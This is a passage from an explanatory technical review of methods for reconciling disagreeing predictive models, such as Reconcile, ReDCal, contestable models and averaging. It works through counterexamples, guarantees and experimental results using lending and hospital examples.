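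The second guarantee covers any subgroup whose share of the population is at least √(4ε + 3α). If model 1 starts out more accurate on that subgroup, model 2's final error there should be at most model 1's starting error plus √(4ε + 3α). At the same settings the square root is 0.975, so the guarantee applies only to groups that make up at least 97.5% of the population, which excludes every minority. Covering a group with a 10% share would require 4ε + 3α to be at most 0.01, for example with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.002.

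### A counterexample at small settings

The second guarantee is also false, even when ε and α are small enough for it to be informative. One counterexample uses ε = α = 0.005, which makes √(4ε + 3α) about 0.19. Groups P and Q each make up 30% of the population. Everyone in P has the outcome and nobody in Q does. Model 1 predicts 1 for both groups, model 2 predicts 0 for both, and the models agree on everyone else.

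Model 1's predictions are higher than Model 2's throughout P and Q, so Reconcile treats the two groups as a single part. Half of the people in it have the outcome. Both models' predictions are 0.5 away from that rate, so Reconcile may patch either model first. The patch moves that model's predictions to 0.5. The other model's predictions are still 0.5 away from the rate, and the next round moves them to 0.5 as well.

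| Average squared error | Model 1 at the start | Model 2 at the start | Both models at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Group Q | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| P and Q together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

(The table leaves out rounding, which is negligible at these settings.)

Each model's error on the two groups together has halved, as the theorem implies it should. But model 1 was perfect on P, and its final error there is 0.25, when the guarantee would allow at most 0.19. The same happens to model 2, which was perfect on Q. Reducing ε doesn't help, because the final error is 0.25 for every ε below 0.5, while the guaranteed limit shrinks towards zero.

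The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Behzad and colleagues first show, correctly, that the two final models have similar errors within P (both are 0.25). They then use the theorem's result that model 1's Brier score cannot rise. That result holds for the whole population, but they apply it within P, where model 1's error did rise. A correct version would compare model 2's final error on the group with model 1's final error there, not model 1's starting error. It would guarantee only that the two models end up about equally good or equally bad for the group. No later version of the paper seems to make this correction.

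Roth and colleagues claim only that, for any large group, either both models are roughly consistent with the data or neither is. This follows from their bound on group averages. In P, both models predict 0.5 for everyone although everyone has the outcome, so neither is consistent with the data.

### The test with a racial minority

Behzad and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a minority gained from reconciliation. In each dataset, they called the largest racial group the majority and the second largest the minority. Model 1 was a random forest, and model 2 had similar overall accuracy. After training, they replaced model 2's predictions for the minority with random ones and ran Reconcile. Model 2 ended up almost as accurate on the minority as model 1.

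A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose the minority is 20% of the population and 30% of its members have the outcome. Model 1 gives each of them 0.3, model 2 gives each a random number between 0 and 1, and the models agree on everyone else. The disagreement region then contains only minority members, and it has two parts, one where model 2's number is higher than model 1's and one where it is lower. Because model 2's numbers are unrelated to the outcomes, 30% of the people in each part have the outcome. Model 1 is therefore right on average in both parts, so Reconcile does not patch it.

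Model 2 is more than 0.2 too high for half of the minority. Its average prediction for this half is 0.75, so the first patch subtracts 0.45. This reduces the disagreement mass to 0.04, below the target share of 0.05, and the procedure stops. Model 2's average squared error on the minority falls from 0.33 to 0.23. It remains slightly above model 1's error of 0.21 because the predictions within the tolerance are still random.

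The experiment is good evidence that a competent model can correct one that fails completely on a group. But it is a favourable case, because one model is better almost everywhere the two disagree. In the hospital case and the case of P and Q, each model is better for a different group, and the models disagree in the same direction on both groups.

This matters because Behzad and colleagues expect a minority to benefit if one of the two models was trained specifically on that minority. Such a model may well be poor for the majority, as at the hospital. In a part where the majority outnumbers the minority, the majority's outcomes largely determine the patch. The experiment did not include a pair with a model trained specifically on a minority.

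### Accuracy on the regions that were patched

In a third lemma, Behzad and colleagues claim that the output is multiaccurate on every part patched during the run, with a score (share × gap²) of at most αε². The 100-person example showed that a model can exceed that limit on a part where Reconcile patched only the other model.

The lemma fails for a patched model too, because a later patch can undo an earlier one. In the next example, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, so the limit is 0.002. The models agree on the remaining 60% of the population, and Reconcile patches only model 1.

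| Group | Share | Outcome rate | Model 2 | Model 1 at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10% | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| S | 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| T | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

In the first round, Reconcile lowers model 1's predictions by 0.5 on R and S, which happens to make them exactly right for both groups. But model 1 is now 0.25 below model 2 on R, so R joins T in the part where model 1 is lower. The average gap there is 0.3, and the second round raises model 1 by that amount on R and T. The models now agree on everyone and the run ends. On R and S together, model 1's average prediction is 0.4 and the outcome rate is 0.25, which gives a score of 0.0045, more than twice the limit.

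The argument for the lemma treats Reconcile as the multiaccuracy algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with a different collection of groups. Unlike that algorithm, which keeps checking all its groups, Reconcile never rechecks the parts it has patched. Ignoring rounding and clipping, a run guarantees a correct average for each model only on the part where that model was last patched.

Even where the lemma holds, it guarantees little about accuracy for a minority. In the counterexample, Reconcile patched only one part of the disagreement region, made up of P and Q together, and both final models match the outcome rate there exactly. But the models' predictions define each part, so a part can include people with very different risks.

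### What naming the groups would add

If P and Q were on a list of groups to check, the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would immediately find the remaining errors, raising the predictions for P from 0.5 to 1 and lowering those for Q from 0.5 to 0. This requires data that distinguish the two groups. The Merge algorithm of Garg and colleagues would not find the errors, because it sorts people only by their pair of predictions, and everyone in P and Q has the same pair.

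Multiaccuracy compares only the average prediction with the average outcome in each group, so errors within a group can cancel out. Suppose the hospital's prediction of 0.36 applies to half of its minority patients, whose outcome rate is 0.6, and the other half get a prediction of 0.7 but have an outcome rate of 0.46. The average prediction and the average outcome are both 0.53, so a multiaccuracy check detects no error. Multicalibration compares predictions with outcomes at each level of prediction within the group, so it would catch both errors.

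*Multiaccuracy* (2018) proves a "do-no-harm" property for its own correction algorithm, meaning that classification error cannot rise significantly on any group the algorithm audits. The second guarantee was meant to provide this kind of protection. To add something similar to Reconcile, the hospital could apply the formula for Δ_G to each named group before every patch. If the patch would reduce a group's accuracy, the hospital could give that group its own patch. This would require estimating a further average from the same validation data.

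The list of groups doesn't always have to be drawn up in advance. In the last part of their paper, Roth and colleagues describe a contestable model, which anyone can challenge by naming a group. If the group is large enough and the gap is substantial, the procedure accepts the challenge and patches the model. Otherwise it rejects the challenge. Members of P could therefore get their predictions corrected after reconciliation if somebody noticed the problem.

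Another approach, from Globus-Harris and Garg's *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity*, is to check whether any model in a class beats the most accurate one on a target group. When such models exist, their method combines them into a predictor that beats the most accurate model on all the affected groups at once. For P and Q, the ideal combination uses model 1 on P and model 2 on Q, which keeps the perfect predictions for both groups. Globus-Harris and Garg also show that if a predictor is multiaccurate across every combination of a group and a model in the class, no model in the class can do better on any of the groups.

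All of this depends on knowing which groups matter. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports that industry has made little use of multicalibration, partly because existing methods require developers to specify the groups by hand, which they often find difficult. The paper adds that these methods may not scale and can worsen other measures of performance, including log loss.

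Ten yes-or-no attributes combine to define 1,024 separate groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that multicalibration protects only groups that someone specified beforehand or that the audit flagged. It proposes a Bayesian check on every subgroup in the data and has the model abstain where it cannot make consistent predictions.

Small groups are hard to protect with any of these methods because their outcome rates are hard to measure. If the validation set contains only 30 of the hospital's disputed minority patients, their measured outcome rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. An error of 24 points would probably show up, but an apparent error of ten points could easily be due to chance.

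## When agreed probabilities still lead to different decisions

Reconcile compares only probabilities, so two models can pass its test and still lead to opposite decisions about the same person. Running Reconcile can even make decisions conflict that agreed before.

### From a probability to an action

To turn a probability into a decision, the bank needs to know what each mistake costs. Suppose it loses C by lending to someone who defaults and R by refusing someone who would have repaid. If the probability of default is p, lending has an expected loss of pC and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − p)R. The bank should therefore refuse when

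p > R/(R + C).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. The cut-off of 0.02 for a suspected blood clot implies that missing a clot is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

A loss function measures how bad each action is under each outcome, and the best response is the action with the lowest expected loss. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that if a model is calibrated, treating its predictions as the true probabilities does at least as well on average as any other way of turning them into actions. If the model is not calibrated, trusting its predictions leads to a higher average loss than necessary, and the paper uses the difference to measure miscalibration.

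Two predictions within ε of each other can lead to different decisions only if both lie within ε of the cut-off. After Reconcile, the share of people with conflicting decisions is therefore at most α plus the share whose prediction from model 1 is within ε of the cut-off. A smaller ε narrows this range but cannot eliminate it. With ε = 0.2 and a cut-off of 0.5, the range is 0.3 to 0.7. With the blood clot cut-off of 0.02, it is 0 to 0.22, so the models could give a patient probabilities of 0.01 and 0.20, which lead to different decisions, and still count as agreeing.

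### How reconciliation can split a decision

Suppose model 1 gives everyone in a group of applicants a 0.9 probability of default, model 2 gives them 0.6, and 45% of them default. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank refuses the whole group whichever model it uses. But the predictions differ by more than 0.2, so Reconcile patches one of the models. Model 1 is too high by 0.45 and model 2 by 0.15, so Reconcile lowers model 1's prediction to 0.45. The predictions then differ by 0.15 and the procedure stops. The bank would now lend to the whole group if it used model 1, but would still refuse the whole group if it used model 2.

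If either mistake has a loss of 1, refusing this group has an average loss of 0.55 and lending has an average loss of 0.45. Both models led to refusal before the patch, and model 1 now leads to lending, which is the better choice. But a bank that keeps using model 2 will go on refusing these applicants, who can now point to a reconciled model that would lead to their approval.

At the invented bank, whether the models' decisions still conflict after reconciliation depends on how Reconcile breaks ties. For renters in old jobs, the housing model (0.7) and the job model (0.4) are equally far from the true default rate, so Reconcile may patch either. If it raises the job model to 0.55, both models lead to a refusal. If it lowers the housing model to 0.55, the job model stays at 0.4 and the decisions still conflict. The same is true of owners in new jobs. These two groups make up half of the bank's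 applicants and account for all the conflicting decisions, so reconciliation could settle all of the conflicts or none of them.

Conflicts also remain on real data. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial Multiplicity*) ran Reconcile on four tabular datasets with a tolerance of 0.05 and a target share of 0.02. The two reconciled models still gave some people different decisions.

### Agreement on a worse decision

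Reconciliation can also remove a conflict by making both models wrong. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, by Du, Ngo and Wu, proves a general version of the earlier counterexample, in which model 1's share of correct answers fell from half to none. The theorem uses two equally common kinds of case, and the gap φ between the models can be any number above the tolerance and below 1/3.

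| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Model 1 at the start | 1/2 − φ/2 | 1/2 − 3φ/2 | 1/2 − φ |
| Model 2 | 1/2 + φ/2 | 1/2 − φ/2 | 1/2 |
| Model 1 after the patch | 1/2 + φ/2 | 1/2 − φ/2 | 1/2 |

Only model 1's average differs from the true rate, so Reconcile adds φ to its predictions. This makes the two models identical and lowers model 1's Brier score by φ².

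Suppose the decision-maker acts when the prediction is above 1/2, and each wrong decision incurs a loss of 1. Model 1's average loss then rises from 1/2 to 1, however small φ is. At φ = 0.01, the Brier score improves by only 0.0001 while the decision loss doubles.

Du, Ngo and Wu also give a milder example with eight patients, in which a hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 1/2. The two models differ substantially on only two of them. Reconciliation makes the predictions agree for all eight, but it moves model 1's prediction for one healthy patient above the cut-off. A hospital using model 1 would now treat this patient unnecessarily, which it would not have done before reconciliation.

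In both examples, the patch corrects an average over people who need different decisions. After the patch in the theorem, model 1 recommends action only in case 1, where its prediction is above 1/2 and the outcome never happens. Checking the predictions separately for each recommended action would make the error obvious.

### Decision calibration

Decision calibration requires exactly that check. For a yes-or-no outcome, a model is decision-calibrated with tolerance β if, for every action,

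(share of people for whom the model recommends the action) × |average outcome − average prediction among them| ≤ β.

Du, Ngo and Wu adapt the definition from Zhao and colleagues (2021). With more than two possible outcomes, it compares the whole list of average probabilities with the outcome frequencies.

Suppose the bank uses its model to refuse 4,000 applicants, whose average predicted probability of default is 0.7. If the model is decision-calibrated with a very small β, about 2,800 of them would default on a loan. The bank then knows what its refusals cost and that lending to all 4,000 would cost more. Decision calibration requires the average prediction to match the default rate only among the people the bank refuses and among those it accepts, not at every level of probability as full calibration does.

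Decision calibration doesn't make two models agree, however. The bank's housing and job models are both perfectly calibrated, and therefore decision-calibrated, yet they lead to opposite decisions for half of the applicants. Du, Ngo and Wu prove that for any share of the population below one half, there are two decision-calibrated models that conflict on that share.

A stricter check does force agreement. Among all the applicants whom the bank would refuse under model 1 and accept under model 2, model 1's average prediction is above 0.5 and model 2's is at most 0.5, so at least one model must be miscalibrated on this group, just as in Reconcile's own test. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) uses this kind of condition for two parties who take turns announcing their preferred actions. Each party's predictions must be right on average, given both its own action and the one the other party last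 announced.

### How ReDCal works

Du, Ngo and Wu's algorithm, ReDCal (short for Reconcile Decision Calibration), looks for conflicting actions instead of distant probabilities. The user supplies two models, one or more loss functions, a target share α, a calibration tolerance β and a margin γ, which excludes near-ties. (The paper uses different letters for some of these.) Each round has four steps:

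1. For every loss function and every pair of different actions, find the cases where model 1 recommends one action and model 2 the other. Count a case only if, by at least one model's own prediction, its action is better than the other by more than γ. If every such set has a share below α, stop.
2. Take the largest set and measure how much the two actions really differ in average loss. Compare this with the difference that each model's predictions imply, and pick the model that is further off.
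3. Patch that model on the whole set, so that its average prediction matches the average outcome.
4. Decision-calibrate the patched model within the set. Group the cases by the action it now recommends, patch the group with the largest error, and regroup. Continue until every group is within β.

The last step guards against the kind of harm in the theorem, where a patch that is right on average moves some cases to the wrong side of the cut-off.

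At the invented bank, with equal costs and γ = 0.1, ReDCal might start by lowering the housing model's prediction for renters in old jobs to 0.55. Reconcile could stop there, but the two models still lead to different decisions, so ReDCal runs another round and raises the job model's prediction from 0.4 to 0.55. Both models now lead to a refusal. After ReDCal does the same for owners in new jobs, the bank makes the same decision about every applicant under either model, and each model's average loss falls from 0.35 to 0.325.

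In the theorem's example with φ = 0.3, ReDCal examines only case 1, because neither model recommends action in case 2. Model 2 is further from the truth in case 1, so ReDCal lowers its prediction from 0.65 to 0 and stops. Model 1's loss stays at 1/2, and model 2's falls from 1 to 1/2. Both models are still wrong about case 2 because ReDCal, like Reconcile, does not test for errors that the models share.

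### What the guarantees cover

Let d be the number of possible outcomes, A the number of actions, and B₁ and B₂ the starting Brier scores, here summed over all possible outcomes. Du, Ngo and Wu's main theorem states that:

1. ReDCal stops after at most 4d(B₁ + B₂)/(γ²α) rounds.
2. Every round lowers the Brier score of the model it patches by at least γ²α/(4d).
3. A model's decision loss rises by at most β√d × A for each round that patches it.
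4. At the end, for each loss function and each pair of actions, fewer than a share α of cases are in conflict by more than the margin.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score summed over both possibilities is twice the usual score. In terms of the usual score, the limit on rounds is 16 times the sum of the two classifiers' scores, divided by γ²α. This is Reconcile's limit with the margin in place of the tolerance.

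The limit on rounds doesn't depend on β, so a user can choose a tiny β to keep any rise in decision loss negligible. But in the theorem, the patches in step 4 are part of a single round. The paper's limit on the total that includes these patches grows as 1/β² for small β.

ReDCal can leave some conflicts unresolved because its margin excludes cases that are near-ties under both models. With equal costs and γ = 0.1, those are the cases where both predictions lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The bank loses little whichever way it decides these cases, but its decision still determines whether the applicant gets the loan.

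The target share α also applies to each ordered pair of actions separately. Two actions give two possible conflicts, so the total share of cases in conflict can approach 2α. Ten actions give 90 possible conflicts, so at α = 0.01 the guarantee would allow conflict in almost 90% of cases.

The theorem also does not limit the difference between the probabilities. In the earlier example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, ReDCal would change nothing, because the bank refuses the group under both models. The predictions would stay 0.3 apart, although the paper's conclusion and Behzad and colleagues both describe ReDCal as making models agree on predictions as well as actions. Both models would still lead to the worse decision. If these were the only people refused, decision-calibrating each model first would lower both predictions to 0.45 and lead the bank to lend to them.

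The third guarantee is false when there is more than one loss function. Suppose a hospital uses two models both to prescribe medication, with a cut-off of 0.5, and to decide on surgery. The cut-off for surgery is 0.8 because an unnecessary operation has a loss of 1 and a missed one has a loss of 0.25. Model 2 gives every disputed patient a 0.4 probability of being ill. Model 1 gives half of them a probability of 0.81, and 90% of that half are ill. It gives the rest a probability of 0.79, and none of them are ill.

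The models conflict over medication for all of these patients and over surgery for only half, so ReDCal starts with medication. It lowers model 1's predictions by 0.35, to 0.46 and 0.44, so that their average matches the overall illness rate of 0.45. Model 1 now recommends neither treatment for anyone in the set, and with the average already correct, step 4 changes nothing. Model 1 also agrees with model 2 on every action, so the run ends. The average loss from medication decisions in the set has fallen from 0.55 to 0.45. But model 1 no longer recommends surgery for the half who are mostly ill, and the average loss from surgery decisions has risen from 0.05 to 0.1125. The guarantee would allow almost no such rise if β were tiny.

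The proof assumes that, before the patch, the model recommended the same action for everyone in the set. This holds only for the decision used to define the set, so the argument is sound with a single loss function. With several loss functions, step 4 could group cases by both the old and new recommendations, but this would require estimating more averages.

All of this assumes that the loss is linear, meaning that expected outcomes are enough to calculate the expected loss from each action. Every loss function for a yes-or-no outcome meets this condition, but the condition can fail when a model predicts an amount. For example, a bank might pay a penalty only when its losses exceed a reserve, and it can't work out how often that happens from its average loss alone.

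The paper also extends ReDCal to more than two models and to decisions with unlimited possible actions, such as choosing a dose. For these decisions, it splits the conflicts by which outcome's probability the models disagree on and which model gives the higher probability, so that opposite errors cannot cancel out.

### The experiments

Du, Ngo and Wu compared four procedures on two sets of images: Reconcile, decision calibration of each model separately, ReDCal, and decision calibration followed by ReDCal.

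| | ImageNet (everyday objects) | HAM10000 (skin lesions) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two pretrained networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, each about 88% accurate |
| Data for calibration and testing | 40,000 and 10,000 images | 20% of the images for each |
| Possible outcomes | 100 classes, drawn at random for each run | 7 skin diseases |
| Actions | 10 | Treat or do not treat |
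| Loss function | Random | Based on medical knowledge, plus random noise |
| Target share (α) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Margin (γ) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Calibration tolerance (β) | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Runs | 500 | 10 |

On test images from both datasets, ReDCal brought the models' decision losses closer to the lowest possible loss than Reconcile did, and Reconcile sometimes raised the average loss. Running ReDCal after decision calibration brought the losses closer to that minimum than decision calibration alone did.

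Reconcile improved the Brier score more than ReDCal did. This fits their design, since ReDCal doesn't correct large differences in probability when they don't affect the action. On ImageNet, decision calibration followed by ReDCal improved the Brier score the most. That also makes sense, because decision calibration covers every example for which a model recommends an action, including those on which the models agree.

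Du, Ngo and Wu found that ReDCal took about as many rounds as Reconcile on 100 ImageNet classes, but converged more slowly on all 1,000.

The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't give numbers for the improvements. It also doesn't report how often the recommended actions still differed at the end, although its abstract says the models agree on them "almost everywhere". On the calibration data, the stopping rule ensures that each type of conflict is rare, apart from near-ties. But with ten actions on ImageNet, there are many types of conflict, which together could affect a large share of cases.

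The theory gives no guarantee for the test images either. Without constants and logarithms, the paper's sample-size formula is about d³/(α³γ²), which comes to 10¹⁸ images at the ImageNet settings. Only 40,000 are available. As with Reconcile, the method may work with far less data than the proof requires, but this would have to be tested.

The results with random loss functions show that the gains don't depend on one particular way of weighting mistakes. They are weaker evidence about actual lending or medical decisions, where one mistake may be far worse than another and many predictions may lie close to the cut-off.

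### Later work on cut-offs and limited places

Later research has mostly changed how decision-makers respond to a single model's predictions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) considers rounding predictions into buckets and choosing one action for each bucket. Each bucket contains many cases, so the decision-maker gets a better estimate of the true outcome rate for each choice. Two models could still disagree after rounding, because nearby predictions can fall into different buckets. If the bank rounded to the nearest tenth and refused at 0.6 or above, predictions of 0.54 and 0.56 would lead to opposite decisions.

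*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends decision calibration to nonlinear losses. It uses a smoothed rule, which makes actions with a lower estimated loss more likely but doesn't always choose the lowest. Applicants with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 would then have nearly the same chance of a loan, so a small difference between two models would matter much less. But the decision would be partly random, so two applicants with identical records could get different outcomes.

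A different problem arises when only a fixed number of applicants can be accepted. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that in such settings, reconciliation and averaging may not deliver the fairer decisions their supporters hope for. Suppose the bank can make only one more loan and has three applicants. Model 1 gives them default probabilities of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, and model 2 gives them 0.34, 0.32 and 0.30. The predictions never differ by more than 0.04, but the safest applicant under one model is the riskiest under the other. ReDCal doesn't address this conflict, because its loss functions treat each applicant separately, while here the decision about one applicant depends on the predictions for the other two.

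## More than two models, and the comparison with averaging

A lender often has more than two candidate models, but Reconcile handles only one pair at a time. Behzad and colleagues worked with sets of up to 12 classifiers, and a set of 12 contains 66 pairs. The lender could instead average the models' predictions, which gives every applicant a single number and needs no labelled data.

### When a third model arrives

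Reconciling one model with another can undo its agreement with a third. Suppose half of all applicants default, and three models give everyone probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. At ε = 0.2, models 1 and 2 agree but models 1 and 3 don't. Model 1 is further from the truth than model 3, so Reconcile raises its prediction to 0.5. Model 1 now agrees with model 3 but disagrees with model 2, which is 0.3 lower. As *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* points out, a new disagreement like this means there is still an error to correct. In this example, model 2's prediction is 0.3 too low.

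The lender could keep reconciling pairs of models until every pair disagrees on less than a share α of cases. This must end for the same reason as with two models, and the total number of patches is at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the models' starting scores. With ε = 0.2, α = 0.05 and 12 models that each score at most 0.25, the limit is 24,000 patches, compared with 4,000 for two such models. If the lender has all the models at the start, the counting argument behind Reconcile's sample size still applies, and the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

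Du, Ngo and Wu extend ReDCal to k models by choosing one base model and comparing it with each of the others, instead of checking every pair. In each round, the algorithm finds the largest set of cases on which the base model and some other model lead to different actions, then corrects one of the two as ReDCal does for a pair. This takes roughly k times as much data as ReDCal needs for two models.

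The other models then agree with each other only indirectly, through the base model. If two of them each conflict with the base model on 1% of cases, they can conflict with each other on 2%. Similarly, two models whose probabilities are each within 0.2 of the base model's can be 0.4 apart.

### Contestable models

Rivals may also turn up one at a time, built by people who have seen how earlier disputes ended. Roth and colleagues note that simply running Reconcile again for each new rival would require fresh data every time. Their contestable model, which came up earlier as a way to correct errors on subgroups, instead keeps one labelled dataset for its whole life and uses it to judge every challenge. A challenge works as follows:

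1. The challenger names a group, such as one part of a disagreement region.
2. The procedure measures the group's share of the dataset times the gap between its average outcome and average prediction. It adds random noise and compares the size of the result with a threshold, which is also noisy.
3. If the result is below the threshold, the procedure rejects the challenge and reveals nothing else.
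4. If the result is above the threshold, the procedure measures the share and the gap again with new noise and patches the model.

In the 100-person example, model 1 predicts 0.7 for group A, which is 30% of the population and has an outcome rate of 0.5. Multiplying the group's share by the gap between its outcome rate and the prediction gives 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.06. For group B, the product is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, and ignoring noise, a challenge about A would succeed and one about B would fail.

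The noise protects the dataset from overuse. Without it, someone could submit thousands of random groups, note which ones had slightly more defaults than predicted, and combine them into a large group whose gap exists only in this dataset. With the noise, replacing any single case in the dataset would barely change the probability of any reply, a property called differential privacy. Roth and colleagues apply an existing theorem that if answers have this property and are accurate on the dataset, they are also accurate on the population.

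The noise also makes each patch imprecise. The proof allows a shift of between half and one and a half times the true gap, and any shift in that range achieves at least three quarters of the possible improvement.

The number of challenges that a contestable model can handle grows exponentially with the size of its dataset. Going from a thousand challenges to a million only about doubles the data required. The number of successful challenges has a fixed limit no matter how many rivals appear, because each success lowers the model's squared error by at least a set amount.

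This durability is expensive. To reconcile two contestable models, Roth and colleagues require datasets on the order of

log(K/δ) × √log(1/δ) / (α³ε⁶),

where K is the number of challenges and δ sets the risk of failure. At ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this is 125 million cases before constants and logarithms. The equivalent figure for one ordinary run of Reconcile is 200,000.

Much of the difference comes from a loose step in the proof. The procedure tests share × gap, but the proof bounds this product from below using the smaller share × gap². By the reasoning behind Reconcile's lemma, share × gap is at least α/2 × ε/2, or αε/4, for one of the two models. Using this bound directly replaces ε⁶ with ε³ and cuts the rough figure from 125 million to one million.

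### Passing one model down the list

Behzad and colleagues propose sequential reconciliation, which turns a set of models into one. It reconciles two models picked at random, keeps one of the results, reconciles that with another model from the set, and continues until it has used them all. For 12 models this takes 11 reconciliations instead of 66. To score a new applicant, the lender generally has to run all 12 models.

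After each run, the method keeps one of the two models, chosen either at random or for its lower Brier score. Behzad and colleagues argue that the choice hardly matters when α is small, since the two models are then "essentially equivalent". But equivalence also requires a small tolerance ε, because at ε = 0.2 two reconciled models can differ by 0.2 for every applicant.

The order of the models also affects the final error. On the Adult income data, one order gave an error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. This difference of 0.009 is three quarters of 0.012, the average improvement of sequential reconciliation over picking a model at random across all the tasks. The best order maximises the total of share × gap² over all the patches, but 12 models have more than 200 million possible orders, and searching through them on the validation data would risk overfitting.

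A different order can give the same applicant a different probability, which is awkward for a method meant to avoid an arbitrary choice of model. The lender could fix the order before seeing any results, which would at least prevent it from choosing the order that gives the results it prefers.

### Disagreement within a set

Behzad and colleagues also used Reconcile to make whole sets of models more consistent. They measured inconsistency mainly by ambiguity and discrepancy. Their version of ambiguity is the difference between the highest and lowest prediction for a person, averaged over everyone. For yes-or-no decisions, ambiguity is instead a share of people. Discrepancy is the largest average absolute difference between any two models' predictions. They built the new sets in four ways.

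| Models in the new set | Runs of Reconcile for 12 models | Fall in ambiguity | Fall in discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models from every pair | 66 | 0.046 | 0.081 |
| One model from every pair | 66 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| A random selection from the reconciled pairs, as many as in the original set | 66 | 0.143 | 0.120 |
| The model kept after each step of sequential reconciliation | 11 | 0.202 | 0.149 |

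Every method reduced disagreement, and the one that took the least computation reduced it most. But part of the pattern comes from how the sets were built. Taking fewer models from the same collection can narrow the range between the highest and lowest predictions but never widen it, which favours the second and third rows over the first. In the last row, the model kept at one step can be the one kept at the step before, perhaps with a few more patches. The new set may therefore contain several versions of one model, which naturally agree with each other.

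Order mattered here as well. On the COMPAS data, both ambiguity and discrepancy differed by more than 0.1 between some orders, which is large compared with the decreases in the table.

### Adding models that know nothing

In another test, Behzad and colleagues replaced the models in a set with random predictors, one at a time. Sequential reconciliation kept its accuracy until they had replaced every model, while majority voting got much worse after two or three replacements. They repeated the experiment 20 times with similar results.

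As in the test with a racial minority, reconciliation does well here because the outcomes follow the good model's predictions, so the patches change the random model. Behzad and colleagues also point to their 4ε + 3α guarantee, but at their settings it is too weak to explain the result.

The collapse of voting is harder to explain. Three random votes can't overturn nine that agree, so either the sets were small or the real models' votes were often close. Averaging probabilities should be less sensitive to random models. Suppose nine models correctly give a group a probability of 0.3 and three others give random numbers between 0 and 1. The random numbers then add only about 0.004 to the group's expected Brier score of 0.21. The experiment used averaging only for the crime task, where the outcome is a number and a vote makes no sense.

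### Why averaging lowers error

The average of two models is never less accurate than the two models are on average. To see this, let r₁ = f₁ − y and r₂ = f₂ − y be the two models' errors on one case. The average prediction has error (r₁ + r₂)/2, and

((r₁ + r₂)/2)² = (r₁² + r₂²)/2 − (r₁ − r₂)²/4.

The outcome cancels out of r₁ − r₂, which leaves f₁ − f₂, the difference between the predictions. Averaging over all cases gives the identity that came up earlier as a sign that two nearly optimal models cannot differ much:

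Brier score of the average = mean of the two Brier scores − D/4,

where D is the average squared difference between the models. Since D doesn't involve the outcomes, the lender can calculate how much averaging will help without a single label.

In the 100-person example, the models score 0.213 and 0.216, for a mean score of 0.2145. Their predictions differ by 0.3 on half the population, so D is 0.045, and averaging the predictions gives a score of 0.2145 − 0.045/4, or about 0.203. After reconciliation, model 1 scores 0.201 and model 2 scores 0.2035. The simple average is therefore still slightly better than reconciled model 2, even though Reconcile used the outcomes of all 100 people. Averaging the two reconciled models gives 0.2014, and the lowest possible score with these three groups is 0.2005.

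Which method does better depends on the true value. The next table shows a part where the models predict 0.7 and 0.4, with ε = 0.2. Each figure is the method's squared error minus that of a perfect prediction for the part.

| Outcome rate | Average of the models (0.55) | More accurate reconciled model | Less accurate reconciled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.01 |
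| 0.4 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging works well when the truth lies between the models' predictions. When one model is right, averaging makes its prediction worse, and when both are wrong in the same direction, much of the error remains. Reconcile can tell these cases apart because it uses labels.

The identity also shows that the average beats the better of the two models if their Brier scores differ by less than D/2. In the 100-person example, the scores differ by 0.003, well below the D/2 of 0.0225, so the average is better. But Behzad and colleagues' definition of a comparable pair allows a difference of 0.05. If two models differ by just over 0.2 on 5% of cases and agree exactly elsewhere, D/2 is only about 0.001, and averaging could easily be worse than using the better model.

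The benefit of averaging grows with the number of models. For k models, the score of the averaged prediction is lower than the models' mean score by (k − 1)/(2k) times the average squared difference between pairs of predictions. This factor is a quarter for two models and 0.46 for 12, and it always stays below a half. Eaton and colleagues trace this result, known as the ambiguity decomposition, to 1994 work by Krogh and Vedelsby.

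### How reconciliation compared in tests

Behzad and colleagues compared sequential reconciliation with four ways of combining models, three of which came from Black and colleagues. They ran each method 100 times per task and scored it by squared error. A negative difference means sequential reconciliation had the lower error.

| Alternative | Difference in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
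| Majority vote | −0.032 | −0.038 to −0.027 |
| A new random model for each person | −0.012 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| One random model for everyone | −0.012 | −0.019 to −0.005 |
| Mean of the predictions (crime task only) | +0.130 | 0.126 to 0.135 |

The reported advantage of averaging over reconciliation, on the one task where Behzad and colleagues tried it, is large but relies on an implausibly high figure of 0.130. In the pairwise tests, some models had squared errors of only about 0.02, almost certainly on the crime task. Behzad and colleagues suggest that a patch may overshoot the right answer when the outcome is a number. Individual predictions can overshoot, but a patch still lowers the average squared error on the validation data, whether the outcomes are numbers or yes-or-no labels.

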